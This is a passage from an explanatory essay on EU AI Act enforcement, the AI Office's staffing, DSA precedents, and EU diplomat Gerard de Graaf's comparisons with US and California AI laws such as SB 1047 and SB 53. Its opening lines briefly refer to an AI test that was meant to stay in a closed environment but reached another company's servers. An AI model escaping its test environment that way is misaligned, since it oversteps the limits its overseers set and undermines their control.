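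These incidents raise the question of whether the Act applies before a model is released, which is also a problem for de Graaf's claim about territory. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. A test that was supposed to stay inside a closed environment but reached another company's servers doesn't clearly fit either category. The Commission told Soares that the duties to control systemic risk run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is a product law built around placing things on the market, and that experts disagree on how its powers apply to unreleased models. If the Commission is right, the Act governs work in a Californian laboratory months before any European can use the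 result, which goes well beyond activity within the single market.

Critics also doubt that the AI Office has enough staff. It had 145 people in July 2026, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on AI safety (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, counted only about 35 people working on enforcement and wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the office was adding 38 people, but Soares found that these posts were only proposed and depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

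Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* supports de Graaf's 2024 warning about recruitment and adds that there are few European AI experts. In July 2026, just before its enforcement powers began, the European Commission (2026) was still advertising for a legal officer to work on AI Act investigations.

Touzet thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. In November a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines. Four months is early to judge a regulator that has to learn the facts before it can accuse anyone, though the group's impatience is understandable.

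### "Months, but not years"

The DSA gives some idea of how long a contested case takes. In June 2024 de Graaf told Euronews that the Commission's investigations of online platforms "could take months, but not years". The Commission had opened the oldest, against Elon Musk's X, on 18 December 2023.

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. The fine came nearly two years after the case began and about eighteen months after de Graaf's 2024 forecast, a longer wait than his word "months" had suggested.

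He predicted the outcome of the case more accurately. He said the Commission might continue with only "one or two elements" to avoid unnecessary delay, and that an appeal was possible. The fine covered the misleading blue check marks that X sold to users, its poor archive of advertisements, and its obstruction of researchers who wanted data. The more contentious questions about illegal content and information manipulation remained unresolved. X challenged the fine in court in February 2026.

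His forecast was right in another case. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. It closed them 105 days later, after TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently. De Graaf had mentioned that companies could propose remedies, and this seems to affect how quickly a case ends more than anything else does.

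AI Act cases will probably divide the same way. A developer that offers to fix a problem could settle within months, and a missing training summary or an unfiled incident report would be a manageable first case. A dispute over whether a company had adequately reduced the risk of losing control of its model would take far longer, because the Commission would have to prove a failure against standards that no court has examined. The first DSA fine came a little over 27 months after the law began to apply to the largest platforms. At the same pace, the first AI Act fine for a general-purpose model would come around November 2028.

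A delay like that would do more harm here than it did with X, which still had its blue check marks two years later. AI companies replace their models much faster. As Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares, a developer can simply say it has shut down the model in question and is using another.

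## How does de Graaf compare Europe with America, and does regulation stifle innovation?

De Graaf has argued that Europe and the United States want similar things from technology policy but pursue them differently. He set this out most fully in the EU Cyber Direct interview of late 2022 or early 2023. He said the EU could turn its aims into binding law and had the political will to do it, while America did not, because of its legal traditions and the divisions in Washington. American lawmakers also prefer to solve one specific problem at a time. American industry writes voluntary technical standards, whereas the EU makes standards part of its legislation.

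He thought Congress was unlikely to regulate the big technology companies soon, except perhaps on privacy and protecting minors. The states, led by California, had "taken over regulatory leadership".

Most of this concerned the DSA and the DMA. But de Graaf also called the White House's AI Bill of Rights a "carbon copy" of the AI Act, and said the only difference was that the American document was voluntary.

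### A carbon copy?

The White House science office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. It listed five things people should be able to expect from automated systems: safety, protection from discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. Like the AI Act, the blueprint covers software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, and it calls for testing before use and monitoring afterwards.

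But the Blueprint starts with the person affected, while the Commission's draft started with the product. Under the Blueprint, a loan applicant should get an explanation and, where appropriate, be able to opt out and deal with a human. The draft required the company selling the credit-scoring software to manage risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible, but it gave the applicant no right to an explanation. The final Act added that right for some decisions. It still has no general right to opt out, although EU data protection law partly provides one.

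The AI Act also bans some practices. The Blueprint warned against a few, such as constant surveillance at work where it would limit people's rights, but had no comparable list. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to show that they meet the rules before selling them, and authorities can check on them later. Even if Congress had made the Blueprint binding word for word, America would still have had no such system of checks.

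So being voluntary was far from the only difference. It would have been more defensible for de Graaf to say that the two governments worried about the same things. As a diplomat, he had obvious reasons to stress agreement, and he tended to do so strongly. In September 2022 he told MLex that a White House statement of principles on platforms "could have come out of Brussels quite easily".

### What happened in Washington

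The agreement on aims did not last. President Biden followed the Blueprint with an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that Europe should not "strangle" the AI industry, as GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* reported.

De Graaf's view of Congress and the states has held up better. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), state legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The Trump administration wanted Congress to block such laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop the proposal. In December Trump issued an executive order that threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national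 policy.

Washington has since moved partly back towards oversight, mostly without legislation. By September 2026 the administration had a voluntary scheme for reviewing some advanced models before release, with government access for up to 30 days. OpenAI's Sam Altman confirmed that his company had submitted its Astra model. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Axios (*EU tech chief*) that the two sides often address very similar concerns, and that America does so through court cases and state laws. De Graaf had made nearly the same argument earlier, and Virkkunen was now making it for the Commission. But a voluntary review that the White House doesn't plan to publish is very different from the AI Act.

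### Sacramento in the spring of 2024

In April 2024 de Graaf went to Sacramento to meet four legislators working on AI: Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, Scott Wiener, Buffy Wicks and Tom Umberg. It was at least the sixth trip there by him or other EU officials in two months, according to *How California and the EU work together to regulate artificial intelligence*, a May 2024 CalMatters article carried by KQED. He told a KQED podcast that he was in Sacramento "probably about once a week". He said that if California's influence in America could join with Europe's in the world, "we can set the standard for the world".

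His office began with the definition of AI, working with Bauer-Kahan and Umberg. De Graaf reasoned that laws with very different definitions can hardly converge later, because a company would first have to work out which of its products each law covers.

This part of the work succeeded when California adopted a common definition of AI for several of its laws in September 2024, in a bill by Bauer-Kahan and Umberg. Like the AI Act's definition, it describes a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The EU was not the only influence, since both texts closely follow a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and Umberg said his committee had also drawn on federal agencies.

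### The three bills and the "70–80%"

De Graaf paid most attention to three bills. He told CalMatters that together they put California at "70%–80% of what we cover in the AI Act". Miller (2024), in *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation*, gave de Graaf's estimate as about 80%. De Graaf does not seem to have explained how he arrived at it.

| Part of the AI Act | Closest bill | What the bill left out |
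|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | None | All of them |
| High-risk uses | AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan): impact assessments and a ban on discrimination by tools that help decide on jobs, housing, credit or health care | Police use, the safety of physical products, checks before sale |
| General-purpose models | SB 1047 (Wiener): safety plans and safeguards for the largest models | Smaller models, copyright, information for companies that build on a model |
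| Disclosure | AB 3211 (Wicks): marks on AI-generated images and videos | Little; parts were arguably stricter than the Act |

The bills touched on three of these four subjects, so the estimate is reasonable as a count of topics but much too high as a measure of legal duties. AB 2930 dealt with discrimination, while the Act's high-risk rules also cover robot surgery, power grids and border control. SB 1047 in its final form applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Act's computing threshold, at a cost of more than $100 million.

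Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research institute, took a harsher view that September. She told KQED that California's legislators were "certainly not leading the world" and were not trying to match Europe. She thought they had spent too much effort on existential risk and too little on specific forms of discrimination.

### None of the three became law

A Senate committee narrowed AB 2930 to cover only employment, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it. Nearly 100 companies had opposed the bill, including Pfizer and the dating company Bumble as well as the big technology firms. AB 3211 ran out of time in the Senate despite support from Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only SB 1047 reached Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

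De Graaf had praised the legislature a few weeks before the veto, when two of his three bills were already dead. "California is a leader," he told CalMatters, and what it had achieved in a year was "not an insignificant feat". His praise was partly justified, because the legislature had passed many narrower bills. Rohol notes in *Is California Leading the Way on AI or Just Causing Chaos?* that Newsom signed 17 AI bills from the 2023–24 session, though she calls the AI Act far more sweeping.

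In vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models without considering whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings. De Graaf had given California similar advice in February, recommending that it regulate the use of AI rather than the technology. But AB 2930, the bill that did regulate uses, had failed a month before the veto.

### What California passed instead

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which The Markup's *California is considering 30 new AI regulations. Trump wants none* (2025) describes as scaled back at first to protection for whistleblowers and a public computing cloud. Newsom had set up an expert group, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency from developers, and Wiener expanded the bill accordingly. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a lead writer of that report and also helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice, so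 ideas could pass between Europe and California without going through de Graaf's office.

SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A large developer that breaks the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models risks a far larger fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

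In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, privacy lawyer Haley Fine argues that the two laws have little in common beyond being governance frameworks. Her argument rests partly on comparing SB 53 with the Act's rules for high-risk systems. But SB 53's counterpart is the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which it closely resembles. Both set a computing threshold and require a risk plan and incident reports.

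New York and Illinois have built on the same pattern. New York's RAISE Act adds an oversight office, and the Illinois law of July 2026 requires independent audits of developers' safety practices. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would turn the three states' approach into federal law and override other state rules.

Laws on high-risk uses have done worse. Colorado passed one in May 2024, and its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told colleagues that "the EU is doing it, so we can do it". The state then delayed it, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center lists Colorado among the states that rolled back or narrowed their laws after Trump's order. In California, Bauer-Kahan's next discrimination bill did not pass in 2025 either, though two state agencies adopted narrower rules on automated decisions. But a law by Wicks did pass that year, and it will require large platforms to show users whether content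 carries a label identifying it as AI-generated.

America has therefore taken up the AI Act's rules for the most capable models, which de Graaf left out of his prepared remarks in Sacramento, but has mostly stalled on regulation by use, which he recommended.

### The case that rules hold Europe back

Critics see little in Europe's approach for America to copy. The R Street Institute, which attacked de Graaf by name in 2024, pointed out that 19 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American and that it is hard to name a major European one. It blamed the GDPR, the DSA and now the AI Act. It warned that if California followed Europe, American developers would be "pinched between bureaucratic claws in Brussels and Sacramento", and China would gain. It wanted Congress to override the states.

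The most damaging evidence comes from Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, who reported to the Commission in September 2024 that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies are European. Nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a valuation of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. A year later he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer.

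TNW's *‘Europe is not the US’* (2025) lists the Swedish prime minister and the head of Bosch among the others who wanted to postpone parts of the Act. The head of Mistral, France's leading AI developer, also wanted a delay. Gabriele Mazzini, the main writer of the Commission's 2021 draft, said in September 2025 that alarmism and time pressure don't produce solid laws, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*.

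### De Graaf's replies

In the EU Cyber Direct interview, de Graaf called it a myth that regulation stifles innovation. He said people on the West Coast rarely think about Europe and so rely on caricatures, such as the idea that Europeans regulate because they can't compete. Some American criticism does fit this description. In March 2024 the general counsel of NetChoice, a tech industry group, summed up the European approach as "we must ban the technology" (eNCA's *California looks to Europe to rein in AI*), although the AI Act leaves most AI alone. But Draghi, Bosch and the man who drafted the law have also raised objections, and theirs can't be explained by ignorance of Europe.

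He gave a better answer in May 2024, while discussing AI laws in the American states. "I always say it's bad rules that stifle innovation," he told Miller. "Good rules can actually support innovation and often do." This is sensible, but it leaves open whether the AI Act's rules are good.

De Graaf's main example of a good rule is a uniform one. Speaking about federal legislation in America, he told MLex in 2022 that companies may dislike parts of a law but at least get "one set of rules for one market". The interviewer noted that the EU had the same reason for its platform laws. Magnus Brunner, an EU commissioner, made a similar case for the AI Act in Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026). This is a strong argument against 27 different national AI laws, but a weaker one against having no AI law. A single text also does not guarantee uniform treatment when national authorities supervise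 most AI systems.

De Graaf also thinks it is too early to declare a winner. In the same MLex interview, he compared the contest to a football match at half-time, with Europe behind "2-0, maybe 3-1" after losing social media and online marketplaces. He expected Europe to compete in fields such as health, green technology and financial services. In December 2023, he told a business breakfast that the EU had produced about 150 start-ups worth over $1 billion in two years (CalChamber's *Strong EU-California Relations Help Strengthen Both Economies*). That figure does not measure how many of them then left, which was part of Draghi's complaint.

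De Graaf gave all these replies before Draghi's report came out. He had a chance to answer it on 21 April 2025, when Stanford invited him and the Finnish diplomat Heikki Hietala to discuss whether Europe should "regulate or innovate". The announcement, CISAC's *Europe and AI* (2025), quoted Draghi's figure of four companies in the top 50. No recording or report of the debate seems to be public.

### Money, borders and rules

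The AI Act can't have caused the gap that R Street and Draghi describe. Amazon, Google and Facebook were already giants before the GDPR applied in 2018, and most of the AI Act's duties apply only from 2025 or later. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* makes this point and names divided capital markets, energy costs, and difficulty keeping talent and getting computing power and data as more immediate barriers.

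De Graaf had made a similar point about funding in March 2023, when he told Wanat that rounds of $50 million to $100 million were still hard to find in Europe. Draghi's figures support him, since funds in the EU raise 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% in the United States. De Graaf's office, the EU Office in San Francisco, reported that many European founders at a meeting it hosted in May 2026 named access to finance and market fragmentation as their main problems. The office's guests may not be a fair sample, but they had little reason to avoid criticising Brussels. Clark Parsons of the European Startup Network also thinks capital drives departures to San Francisco more than regulation does, though he asks why Europe regulated AI before fixing its funding (Science|Business' *EU is ‘losing the narrative battle’ over AI Act, says UN adviser*).

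Still, the causes overlap more than this suggests. Fragmentation is largely a matter of rules, because a start-up that expands from Lisbon to Warsaw faces different company, tax and employment laws. Investors also put less money into a business if they expect compliance to reduce its returns, and they can do so years before a law applies. The shortage of capital is therefore partly a result of regulation.

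The critics also mix up different laws. Apple held back its AI features in the EU in 2024 because of the DMA, and Meta delayed its assistant there after the Irish privacy regulator stepped in. Both delays disadvantaged European users, but neither is evidence of the AI Act's effects. Nagrath warns that the Act's compliance costs and possible fines could deter American investment in AI. Nobody can test much of this forecast yet because the high-risk rules have been postponed.

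On this evidence, the AI Act has so far been a minor cause of Europe's weakness. It could become a larger one, especially for small companies that sell high-risk systems and can't spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over many customers.

### Does the Digital Omnibus concede the point?

The EU has acted on some of the criticism. The Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Machinery makers now have to follow only the safety rules for their own sector, and software that merely assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically as a high-risk safety component (White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026)).

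The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. These standards are supposed to define what the Act's requirements mean in practice, such as what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Without them, a small developer has to guess and then defend its guess to a regulator.

But the Commission also had a broader motive. When it dropped a planned law on AI liability in early 2025, Virkkunen said it was softening its rules to encourage innovation and investment, not because of American pressure. When the Commission announced the Omnibus deal, it likewise promised "to boost innovation". It would have little reason to simplify the rules for that purpose if they placed no burden on companies.

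By de Graaf's own test, the EU has admitted through the Omnibus that some of its rules were bad, or at least not ready, but not that regulating AI was a mistake. The Omnibus kept the duties on general-purpose models, added to the list of banned practices, and gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The tech lobby group CCIA (2026) complained of "minimal improvements", while civil society groups accused the Commission of undermining laws it had recently championed.

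De Graaf does not seem to have discussed the Omnibus in public, and it is in tension with one of his arguments. He told Wanat in 2023 that investors like Europe because it is predictable: "The last thing they like is changing conditions." Negotiators reached their deal less than three months before the August 2026 deadline, and the amendments took effect days before it. The sixteen-month delay helped recruitment software companies that had done nothing to prepare, but those that had spent two years preparing no longer needed it.
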